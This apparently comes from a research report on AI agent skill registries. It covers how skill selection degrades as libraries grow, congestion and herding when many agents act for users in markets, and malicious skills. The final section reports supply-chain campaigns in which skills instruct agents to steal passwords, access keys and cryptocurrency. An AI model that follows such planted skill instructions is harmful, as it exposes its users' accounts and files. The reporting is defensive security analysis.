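In another design, a separate search program compares the request with every skill and passes a handful to the model. It often uses embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. *SkillRouter* (2026) points out that this program can read each skill in full, while the model usually sees only names and descriptions.

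### How similar skills interfere

*SKILL++* (2026) gives the example of a user with a skill for writing AI papers, which the assistant opens whenever the user asks for help with such a paper. Then the user adds a skill for writing biology papers that has the same name and description, and the assistant opens that one instead, even though neither the first skill nor the model has changed.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose skills for programming requests as the library grew from 27 skills to 731. Many of the added skills were deliberately similar to earlier ones. Each request needed three to five skills, and the model could choose five. Missing even one needed skill counted as a failure. The model chose all the right skills for 115 requests when those skills first became available, but it failed on 62 of the same requests once the library was full.

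In 46% of the errors, a similar new skill replaced the needed one. In another 41.5%, generic or redundant new skills filled the available places. If the person with the French invoices had five more invoice readers, the readers could take all five places and leave no room for the currency converter. The converter's maker would then lose a use to skills that do a different job.

This is a negative effect within the group of makers. The user loses too, unless the newcomer's skill does the job just as well.

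Makers may also have an incentive to make the problem worse. A broad description gets a skill chosen more often but diverts requests meant for other skills. A maker who wants as many uses as possible would still choose a broad description, because a narrow one may leave the skill unused.

### What happened as libraries grew

Researchers have measured the effect of library size in several ways. Li (*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, 2026) showed models a list of skills and asked them to name the right one. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (*SkillCoach*, 2026) also asked models only to choose a skill, but let them search the library and read whole skills first. Han, Xu and colleagues (*SKILL-USE*, 2026) had agents carry out entire tasks and recorded which skills they opened, as did Liu and colleagues. Lu, Kong and colleagues (*Beyond Static Tools*, 2026)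 tested small programs for scientific calculations. A search passed three programs at a time to the model, and the researchers checked the model's final answers.

| Study | Models | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Invented skills, many of them similar | Over 90% correct with up to 20 skills, about 20% with 200 |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B | Scientific tools, some of them useful | Most scores fell between 100 and 500 tools, but some rose |
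| Zhu and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | Real skills that the task didn't need | Lasting drop at about 27 added skills for DeepSeek and 195 for Opus |
| Han and colleagues | Recent models in Claude Code | Real skills chosen at random | Drop between 1 and 10 skills, little change up to 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 | Real skills chosen at random | Agents opened 73.6% of the needed skills with none added, 53.3% with 100 and 27.4% with 1,000 |

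Zhu and colleagues scored each choice from 0 to 1, with penalties for missing a needed skill and for choosing an unneeded one. They counted performance as having declined once the score fell by at least 0.10 and didn't recover in larger libraries. GPT-5.5 reached that point at about 56 added skills and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 46. These numbers are less precise than they look. The failure rates reported for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that the researchers used only a few tasks.

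### Why the results differ

The similarity of the skills explains much of the difference. Li's 200 skills came from 40 categories, with five related skills in each. A random selection of 20 contains few skills from the same category, but the full set contains all five from every category. The table compares the curve Li fitted to the results with the score of a hypothetical model that always finds the right category and then guesses among its skills.

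| Skills in the library | GPT-4o-mini, from Li's fitted curve | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns are close, so similar skills, rather than the length of the list, could have caused most of the decline. Li describes a critical size beyond which accuracy drops sharply, but the fitted curve falls steadily.

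A separate test supports this explanation. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 clearly different skills. When Li instead used 20 skills made up of ten similar pairs, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points.

Newer models also do worse when the added skills are similar. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87 with 50 unrelated skills added and 0.71 with 50 very similar ones. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.84 to 0.59 in the same comparison.

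Stronger models can handle larger skill libraries. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to choose any needed skill in 80% of cases with about 6,400 added skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 40% of cases with 50,000.

Agents that carry out whole tasks also often fail to open any skill. Han and colleagues found that this caused most of the failures in larger libraries, while agents opened a wrong skill in no more than a few percent of runs. When Liu and colleagues added 1,000 skills, the share of runs in which the agent opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

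When Liu and colleagues asked the same models only to choose skills, the models still found 73.9% of the needed ones among 1,000 irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing a skill competes with starting the task, and that skill descriptions act like extra instructions that the model has to process while it works.

The researchers tested this explanation on ten tasks by replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% they opened with no irrelevant skills. Hiding only the descriptions worked almost as well. A long list therefore does much less harm if its entries don't look like things the agent might do.

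The levelling off that Han and colleagues found between 10 and 30 skills is consistent with the longer decline. Liu and colleagues also found a small drop with ten added skills, and much larger drops with 100 and 1,000, sizes that Han and colleagues didn't test. The software around the model also affects how often it chooses correctly. GLM-5.1 opened the right skill in 32% of tasks in Claude Code and 71% in Codex.

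Most of these experiments couldn't find a benefit from a larger library, because the added skills were useless for the task by design. People usually install a skill because they expect to need it. The study of scientific tools is closer to this, since some of the added tools could help. Lu and colleagues tested three models on four subjects with two ways of searching, for 24 comparisons. Going from 100 tools to 500 lowered the score in 18 of them and raised it in six. The largest fall was 12 percentage points and the largest gain five.

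Lu and colleagues call this "tool overload". They think similar tools push the right one out of the search results and make the final choice harder. But in 23 of the 24 comparisons, a model with 500 tools still did better than the same model with none.

### What poor choices cost the user

An assistant can finish a job even if it leaves a skill unused. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the agents tested by Liu and colleagues succeeded within three attempts on 38.6% of tasks, down from 51.6%. They succeeded on about 29% without any skills, so the crowded library still helped, but it had lost more than half of its benefit.

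The success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested on fewer tasks, fell even less, from 64.9% to 62.2%, although the share of needed skills it opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. In a case like this, skill makers lose far more than users do, because the assistant uses their skills less and finds another way to do the work.

Weaker models may not be able to compensate. *SkillBrowser* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on medical calculations. When the number of skill descriptions it was given rose from 4 to 32, it opened the right skill in 48.7% of cases, down from 76.1%, and its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.6%.

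A large choice can even be worse than none. *EconSkills* (2026) tested agents that looked up economic data on websites. They succeeded on 28.1% of tasks without skills, 11.4% with all 50 skills, and 28.3% with five skills selected by a search. The short list gave no overall benefit and helped only on tasks that closely matched one of the skills.

### From an installed library to a registry

These results do not apply directly to a registry. Li's curve fits libraries of up to 200 skills and is meaningless for a library of 4 million, about as many as SkillsMP lists. At that size, it would put GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at roughly one in 100 million, which is worse than picking a skill at random.

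An assistant whose user has installed 15 skills chooses among those 15, even if the registry lists 4 million. Two makers' skills can make each other harder to choose correctly only if both are available to the same model.

Growth in the registry can still affect the assistant if it leads people to install more skills. Some agents also write their own skills, so their libraries can grow without the user installing anything. A company that gives all its employees the same large library creates the problem directly.

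An agent might also search the registry itself. Its model would then see only a few results, but the search program would have to find them among everything that makers have published. Liu and colleagues tested an embedding search that returned five skills. It found 95.9% of the needed skills when the library held ten irrelevant ones and 62.0% when it held 10,000.

Liu and colleagues added skills at random, but makers often publish near-duplicates of popular ones, so real registries may be harder to search than theirs. *SkillRet* (2026) found that even the best existing search model it tested had limited success finding the right skills in a large collection. Registry size therefore matters for agents that search the registry, but far less than Li's curve suggests.

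### What helps an assistant choose

Choosing skills in a separate step before the task recovers much of the loss. With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, GLM-5 succeeded on 42.7% of tasks when it chose skills while working. When a model first narrowed the list to at most five, GLM-5's success rate rose to 58.5%, about the same as with no irrelevant skills. Telling agents to consider their skills before starting helped less.

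For larger libraries, Liu and colleagues had a model write several search queries, collect the results and choose from them. With this method and 10,000 irrelevant skills, the three models averaged 50.4%, compared with 51.6% when they chose for themselves from a library with no irrelevant skills. The search step typically took 41 seconds with 1,000 skills, though it greatly reduced the number of tokens processed. Its main weakness is that the agent can't use a skill the search left out, even if the agent discovers halfway through the task that it needs that skill.

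The search works better when it covers the skills' full instructions as well as their descriptions. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) cites a result from *SkillRouter* in which accuracy fell by 31 to 44 percentage points when the search left out the full instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 also did much better when it searched 34,000 real skills by meaning rather than by keyword, according to *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026).

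Another approach is to arrange skills in groups, so that the model first picks a group and then a skill within it. Li tried this with libraries of 60 to 120 skills. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. But one group contained "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one of the three counted as correct. A user wouldn't care which of these the assistant chose, though the skills' makers might. Li also built the groups knowing which skills were similar, whereas a registry's operator would have to work that out.

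Better descriptions address the interference more directly. The method in *SKILL++* rewrites a new skill's name and description when the skill is added to the library. The new text states how the skill differs from the most similar existing one and lists related tasks it doesn't cover. With 731 skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose every skill it needed for 76.3% of requests, compared with 36.4% under the original descriptions.

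The newly added skills benefited too, with the model ranking them first for 56.9% of the requests they were meant for, up from 51.9%. Each skill's maker could write a more precise description alone, but only by knowing which other skills a user has installed, so the assistant is better placed to write it.

Shortening the list's entries can also help. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.7 on simulated household tasks with 1,000 skills available. The model scored 47.9 with the full skills and 72.1 with compressed versions.

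Stronger models need less of this help. In Codex, rewriting the descriptions increased how often the model chose all the right skills for a request, by an average of 34.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna but only 11.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a perfect model, however, would have to open both the AI paper skill and the biology one to tell them apart, because their descriptions are identical.

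## Do assistants acting for many people get in each other's way?

Assistants that search, apply and buy for their users can crowd markets that no AI company runs. Sellers or employers may get more requests than they can answer, or the assistants may all pick the same seller while others have room. Researchers have produced both problems with AI agents, but only in simulations. The evidence from real markets comes from people who used AI for help with writing or investing.

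### Cheaper to ask, no cheaper to answer

If agents make searching and applying as easy as Shahidi and colleagues expect, people will request more quotes and apply for jobs they would once have skipped. But each application takes someone else's time to read. In Shahidi and colleagues' example, an employer receives so many tailored cover letters that screening costs more and the right candidate is harder to pick out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether such congestion could erase the gains from easier search, and leave the question open.

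Suppose 100 job seekers face 100 employers, and each employer has time to read ten applications. When each application takes an evening, people apply only for the ten jobs that suit them best. If the applications are evenly spread, employers read them all. With assistants, everyone applies for all 100 jobs, and each employer reads ten applications at random. Employers still read about ten from each person, but these are for random jobs instead of the ones that suit that person best. Nobody can fix this alone, because a person who went back to ten careful applications could expect employers to read only one of them.

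The argument depends on three assumptions: people send more requests when sending them takes less effort, senders ignore the burden on receivers, and receivers can't keep up. The last is the easiest to doubt, because employers can use AI too. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect agents to filter what reaches people. If an employer's assistant reads all 100 applications, it may find a good candidate who would never have applied when applying took more effort.

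An assistant that reads every application or answers every email doesn't create more jobs or let a plumber fix more pipes. But a rejected application wastes little effort if a machine produced it in a few seconds. A more serious problem is that the employer's assistant may have nothing useful to read, because when every letter looks carefully tailored, tailoring no longer shows which applicants made an effort.

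### What happened in hiring

Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this loss of information on the freelance job site Freelancer.com. She measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay a lot more for workers with tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. She estimates that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates come from comparing market equilibria, so they are less direct evidence than the change in what employers would pay.

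This is a negative intra-group effect that arises without a queue. Each applicant who submits a polished letter makes the others' polished letters less informative, and the best applicants lose the most.

A better reader may not be able to recover the lost information. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer with a limited number of places who can observe qualifications and work history but has to infer everything else from reports that applicants can polish. The best hiring rule takes the applicants' costs into account, and it comes closer to using the record alone as applicants with the same record differ more in their ability to polish. This could shut out good people with thin records, so Qian and Yu suggest admitting people with strong records directly and letting some of the others compete through their reports.

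When both applicants and employers use AI, it can also bias hiring. In controlled tests of résumé screening, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that AI use on both sides gave some applicants a systematic advantage over equally qualified ones. Changing the screening model's instructions or taking a majority vote among models substantially reduced the bias.

Employers can waste job seekers' time in the same way. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a large experiment on an online labour market that offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches didn't rise. If employers had previously posted 1,000 jobs and filled 400, they would now post 1,190 and still fill about 400.

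The additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-drafted posts were more generic. Job seekers therefore found it harder to tell which employers were serious, which also hurts the serious employers. Wiles told MIT Sloan that employers may have an incentive to use the tool even though its use harms the market as a whole.

This is the strongest evidence for the argument about volume, because access to the tool was random. But the tool only helped with writing, and each employer still had to decide whether to post. An agent that posted or applied by itself would remove that small obstacle too.

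### A simulated repair market

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay by Rohit Krishnan and a co-author, describes a simulated market in which customers look for contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer gives different weights to six qualities, and a match forms if it is good enough for both sides. AI initially improved the matches, mostly because it could infer more about customers' preferences from messy text than a simpler program could.

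The agents began to get in each other's way when every customer had one that messaged contractors. Requests rose fivefold, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%.

Contractors went from answering 48 requests out of 100 to answering about 10 out of 500. If they had still answered 48, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10%, rather than about 2%. A fixed limit on replies can't explain this. The extra requests apparently reduced the number of replies contractors could send, much as retries can leave a server doing little useful work. The essay says only that responding to so many agents takes a lot of computing.

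Adding money and an exchange recovered most of the lost welfare. Agents could show how strongly their users wanted a match, and they no longer had to contact everyone. If 100 customers each write to 100 contractors, they send 10,000 messages, whereas an exchange needs only 200, one offer from each customer and contractor.

The size of the loss depends on how much attention the simulated contractors had and what each message cost them, so the 88% isn't a forecast for any real market.

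### When there is room elsewhere

Assistants can also crowd each other even when there is room for everyone. Suppose 100 people ask their assistants to book a bicycle repair for tomorrow. The top-rated shop has 20 places, and a slightly lower-rated one has 100. If all the assistants run the same model and rank the shops alike, they all try to book the top-rated shop, which turns 80 away while the other shop stays empty.

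| How the assistants choose | Requests to the top-rated shop | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| All rank the shops alike | 100 | 80 |
| Half prefer each shop | 50 | 30 |
| Each picks the top-rated shop with a 20% chance | About 20 | 1 or 2 on average |
| Each sees how many places are left before asking | 20 | 0 |
| The top-rated shop charges $4 extra | 20 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the extra amount people would pay for the better shop is spread evenly from $0 to $5, so 20 of them would pay at least $4. With the price, the places go to the people who value them most, while with a display of free places they go to whoever asks first. The display also has to update after each booking. If all 100 assistants check at once, they all see 20 free places and ask for one.

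The pile-up loses users only a little time if their 80 assistants can then try the other shop, but it leaves 80 bicycles broken if booking closes first.

Employers in the job market received more applications than they could read, so it would help if people sent fewer. The repair shops had enough room overall, with 120 places for 100 requests, but even if only 50 people wanted a repair, the top-rated shop would still turn 30 away. Spreading the requests across shops helps there, but spreading out applications wouldn't help an employer who has 100 of them and time to read ten.

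### How alike are the choices?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and about 300 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a make of car. Some participants earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, and others for giving a different one.

Two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time when the goal was to match, compared with 31% for two people. When the goal was to differ, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two participants picking letters of the alphabet at random would agree less than 4% of the time.

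The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, which was the right strategy, but they tended to choose the same obscure things. When they had to name a different city from their partner, Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up about 17% of their answers. No city made up more than 3.3% of people's answers.

Pairing different models reduced agreement, but the models still matched each other more often than people did. Giving each copy of a model a different human persona also reduced agreement, as did asking a model to list many answers and pick one at random. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not be more varied. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

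Some field evidence of sameness comes from financial markets. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studies small investors during unexpected ChatGPT outages, when many people lost the same adviser at once. Investors' individual mistakes usually cancel out to some extent, but the paper finds that generative AI turns them into a market-wide risk. Ballestero and colleagues also cite field evidence from cryptocurrency trading.

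### Spreading the load

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market that resembles the repair shops. Every day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each had one load to send, and 20 carriers competed for the work. Each agent ranked three carriers, and the highest-ranked one with room took the load. If none had room, the load stayed behind. Together the carriers could handle 1.3 times the expected demand.

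On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Given the same set of carriers, agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini models all favoured the same one.

The crowding then partly corrected itself, because the favourite carrier turned loads away and raised its price, so agents tried cheaper newcomers. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. But the average price that shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96, on a scale where a delivery was worth 1.2, and their surplus halved. Some of that lost surplus went to the carriers.

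Showing each carrier's remaining capacity, updated during the day, worked much better. The three most popular carriers ended with 29% of recent first choices instead of 46%, and shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Total surplus, which doesn't depend on who pays whom, also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the shippers' gain was more than a transfer. Total surplus rose because carriers took loads that would otherwise have been left behind.

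Mixing the three companies' models lowered the top carriers' share only to 41%, a difference that could be chance. Shorter lists had a clearer effect for GPT and Gemini, since an agent can't choose a popular carrier that isn't on its list. With GPT, the top carriers' share was 43% when every agent could see all 20 carriers, but no more than about 31% when each agent saw a random ten or fewer. Claude's choices stayed spread out however long the list was.

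The same researchers found that correct information can also cause crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had one last chance to finish a job on one of two servers. Server A had just recovered and could handle six jobs, while B could handle two, so the agents could have finished eight in total. The official report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a record of a job that A had just completed.

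Almost all the agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, so they finished about six jobs and left B idle. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently had a 74% chance of choosing A, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

The agents, which chose at the same time and so couldn't have copied each other, made similar choices because they had read identical prompts. Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave each agent a random number, without saying what it was for. Sol finished 7.25 jobs on average when the nine agents in a group had different numbers, and 5.12 when they all had the same number.

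Sol chose A about 73% of the time in both cases, so the different numbers helped only because they made agents in the same group choose differently from each other. They helped Gemini as well, but Haiku still always chose A and Luna almost always did.

In another of their tests, a display of outdated information slowed agents down. This time both servers worked from the start, and 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, which could handle six. The ten that failed all moved to B, which could handle two, and the remaining eight all moved back to A. Without the display, agents mostly tried A again and finished sooner. The freight agents did better because their display included bookings from earlier the same day.

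### Can agents foresee a crowd?

An agent that could predict a crowd could avoid it, unless the others made the same prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested whether 50 agents built on GPT-5 could predict how many others would take part in something. The network effect was positive, meaning each agent benefited when more of the others took part.

The simplest example is a conference that six scholars value at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Attending costs 4.4, and each scholar who attends gains 0.5 for every other attendee. The four keenest should go, because the least keen of them gets 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, while a fifth scholar would get 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4.

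The 50 agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. Any uncertain guesser would make some of this error, because all 50 agents should join at the lowest price, so a wrong guess can only be too low, and none should join at the highest price, so a wrong guess can only be too high. Seeing earlier rounds helped if the price had moved steadily in one direction, but not if it had jumped around.

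A smaller test by the same researchers, *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (2025), found a more one-sided error. When the network effect was strong, six agents built on Alibaba's Qwen models kept expecting a high turnout even after seeing earlier results. At a price that only one agent should have paid, they expected about four to take part. In a market where agents were trying to avoid each other, the same mistake would keep them away from places that still had room.

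*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested agents that had a reason to avoid a crowd. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. An agent won a point if it went and the bar wasn't overfull, or if it stayed home and the bar was overfull. Otherwise it lost a point. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, with the odds set so that average attendance matched the bar's capacity, would have overfilled it in only 26% to 31% of rounds.

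That is a demanding comparison, because the agents were told to maximise their own points. With three agents and one place, self-interested players who chose at random would each go half the time, and together they would overfill the bar in half the rounds. With four agents and two places, they would overfill it in about 57%. The smaller models overfilled the bar about as often as these players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in more than model size.

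Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied how scarcity changes the result. Seven agents ran very small language models, such as GPT-2, and competed for between one and six places. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent demand, and a program converted the prediction into the probability that the agent would ask for a place. In more sophisticated versions, agents also learned from their scores or formed groups with others that behaved similarly.

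The sophisticated versions overloaded the system more often than the simplest one when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but they brought overload close to zero when there were places for more than about 60%. Demand swings when agents act together. In the version with groups, the seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, so three or four often asked for a place at once, which overloaded a system with two places but not one with four.

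The simplest version had an advantage, though. Its agents didn't use a language model to decide. Each asked for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so average demand matched capacity from the start. The experiment therefore shows that random choice with a well-set probability can beat these learning agents, but not that weak models beat strong ones.

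Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from scarcity. When there was only one place, the most successful agents in the version with groups won 84% of rounds, even though the system was overloaded in 91.5%. They won mostly by correctly not asking for the place, since that is the only way to win an overloaded round. Such wins would be of little use to the hospital monitor in Johnson's example, which has to send data over a shared wireless channel.

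### When an idea gets crowded

Assistants can also crowd people's ideas. If a thousand cafés ask the same model for a slogan, each may get a better slogan than its owner would have written but find that others have something very similar. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, express the cost to each user as

cost = γ(1 − e^(−XΔ))

where γ is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other people using the model, and Δ measures how much more alike the model's ideas are than people's own.

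Suppose distinctiveness is worth $100 to each café and Δ is 0.01. Using the model then costs a café about $10 when 10 others use it, $63 when 100 do and $99 when 500 do. If the model's help is worth $50 before this cost, a café benefits from using it only while fewer than 70 others do. If the cafés are identical, the number of users would level off at about 70, where crowding uses up almost all the benefit.

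To estimate Δ, Azad and Baten compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people working without AI. The tasks were to write short stories, invent slogans for a smartphone and think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The models' ideas were less varied than people's on all three. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, or giving the model a range of personalities could narrow the gap.

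The comparison leaves out what people do with a model's suggestions. A café owner who adds her street name, for example, makes her slogan less like the others. The formula also treats average similarity as the chance that two ideas clash, although two slogans can be somewhat alike without customers confusing them. And because the cost approaches the full $100 as the number of users grows, however small Δ is, we can't use the formula to judge whether a model with a million users does serious harm or hardly any.

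## Does growth make a skill marketplace more dangerous?

As skill registries grew in 2026, researchers found thousands of malicious skills in them. There is little evidence that the malicious share of listings rose, and some evidence that it fell. There is too little evidence about individual installations to tell whether they became riskier on average.

A malicious skill is one designed to harm the people who install it, for example by stealing their passwords. An agent follows a skill's instructions with its user's access to files and accounts, so the damage can be serious. Honest makers may suffer too, because users who can't tell good skills from bad ones may come to distrust them all, as buyers do in Akerlof's used-car market.

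### Counts, shares and installations

People who say that growth has made a registry more dangerous may mean that it has more malicious skills, that a larger share of its skills are malicious, or that each installation is more likely to harm the user. These can move in different directions. Suppose a registry grows tenfold, and one of its malicious skills becomes popular:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
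| Skills | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious skills | 50 | 100 |
| Malicious share of skills | 5% | 1% |
| Installations | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Installations of malicious skills | 500 | 51,000 |
| Malicious share of installations | 0.5% | 5.1% |

The malicious share of skills has fallen by four-fifths, but an installation is ten times as risky. The popular skill accounts for 50,000 of the 51,000 installations of malicious skills. Without it, the risk would have fallen to about 0.1%.

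If a registry grows tenfold and its mix of skills stays the same, it will have ten times as many malicious skills. Growth makes the registry less safe only if the malicious share or the risk per installation goes up.

### How many malicious skills there are

The first known campaigns hit ClawHub early in 2026. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), who work for the security software company Snyk, mention one that used more than 30 skills against users of OpenClaw and Claude Code. In early February they scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, though they didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available to install when the report came out. Another audit from that period, cited in *SkillSieve* (2026), found 341 malicious skills among 2,857.

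Later searches were broader and found more malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries. In May, the security company JFrog reported 969 on ClawHub and skills.sh in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). JFrog says it filtered out many false alarms, but it doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the rate can't be calculated.

The largest count comes from another security company, ESET. Its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) reports that the number of skills ESET's systems blocked as malicious rose from about 600 in March to more than 3,000 in May. Over the same period, the number of skills they had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so some of the increase must come from scanning more skills.

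All these figures count listings, and a single attacker can publish hundreds. One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills in the audit of 2,857 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 247 of them belonged to one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, with 78% of those coming from a single account. An increase from 300 malicious listings to 600 could therefore mean that there are twice as many attackers or that one attacker is publishing faster.

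### Whether the share has risen

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ by a factor of more than 100. The largest early study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), collected 98,380 skills in January. It confirmed 157 as malicious, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August, using a scanner owned by Metano Labs, where several of them work. Xiong and Zhang recorded the labels that VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus programs, had given ClawHub's skills by June.

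| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | January | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 0.2% |
| Audit cited in *SkillSieve* | February | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (security company) | February | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (security company) | February | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
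| ESET (security company) | March | 60,000 | Blocked as malicious | 1.0% |
| ESET (security company) | May | About 900,000 | Blocked as malicious | 0.3% |
| VirusTotal labels in Xiong and Zhang | June | 65,175 | Labelled malicious | 0.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues (own scanner) | July–August | 6,309 | Judged malicious | 3.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues (own scanner) | July–August | 6,309 | Judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |

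Other figures are higher. The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the registry's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that ClawHub's own signals marked more than 30% of the skills as suspicious or malicious.

The estimates differ mostly because the studies counted different things. The 13.4% figure covers any skill with a serious warning, such as a download from an unfamiliar source, though people often quote it as the share of malicious skills. Only 76 skills, about a seventh as many, were confirmed attacks. The January figure is low because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that had looked suspicious in a first check, so they could have missed malicious skills among the other 94,000.

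Studies also differ in what they count as malicious. About a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat were tools for breaking into computer systems. Criminals can use such tools, but so can companies testing their own defences, and neither use necessarily harms the person who installs the tool. ESET counts some tools of this kind as malicious.

Comparing these estimates by date can't show whether registries became more dangerous, because even a single study's result can change a lot when its sample changes. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.3% of the first 862 ClawHub listings they scanned, but in only 3.6% after adding another 1,500.

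ESET's figures come closest to showing a trend because the same company counted at both dates. The malicious share of skills fell from about 1% to 0.3%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to 3%. But if ESET began with the registries it considered riskiest, the later skills would have looked safer even if nothing had changed.

Dilution could also explain a falling share of malicious skills. ClawHub was small in February, so one attacker could fill a tenth of it. Excluding ClawHavoc, six of the other 2,522 skills in that audit were malicious, or 0.2%. If all 341 malicious skills had stayed up and nobody had added more malicious ones, they would have made up 0.5% of the 65,175 skills listed in June. A registry may therefore be most dangerous when it is new, has few honest listings and has not yet set up any checks.

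### Whether an installation is riskier

By June, the top 1% of ClawHub's skills had received 21% of its downloads, while half of the skills had 515 or fewer each. The safety of an average installation therefore depends heavily on a few hundred popular skills.

The most popular skills seem safer than the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the least downloaded group of skills, 2.9% of the middle group and 2.0% of the most downloaded. If that pattern is real, the risk per installation is lower than the risk per listing. But only the difference between the most and least downloaded groups is reliable, and SkillsMP, which ranks skills by stars, showed no trend. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most popular skills on both sites, where one malicious skill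 would do the most damage.

This has already happened on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills that posed as the official ones for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and stole login details and access keys. On 11 July, six of them showed a combined 46,600 installations. By 2 August, when the registry took the skills down, the family had more than 1.7 million.

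Zenity Labs belongs to a company that sells security for AI agents, but it qualifies this number. The number adds up installations of six skills, so a person who installed all six counts six times. The first installations date from 5 July, but the skills became malicious only on 11 July. Installing a skill also doesn't mean the agent carried out the harmful part. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people lost anything.

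In a press release on 6 August, Zenity (2026) reported a different malicious skill that had gained more than 250,000 installations over several months and reached the top 150 of a leading registry. Together, the two cases make it hard to argue that popular skills are safe. Calculating the rate of malicious installations would also require the total number of installations on the same registry over the same weeks. If skills.sh had 20 million installations in July, the Paperclip family would have been a disaster, but if it had 2 billion, an average installation would have been quite safe.

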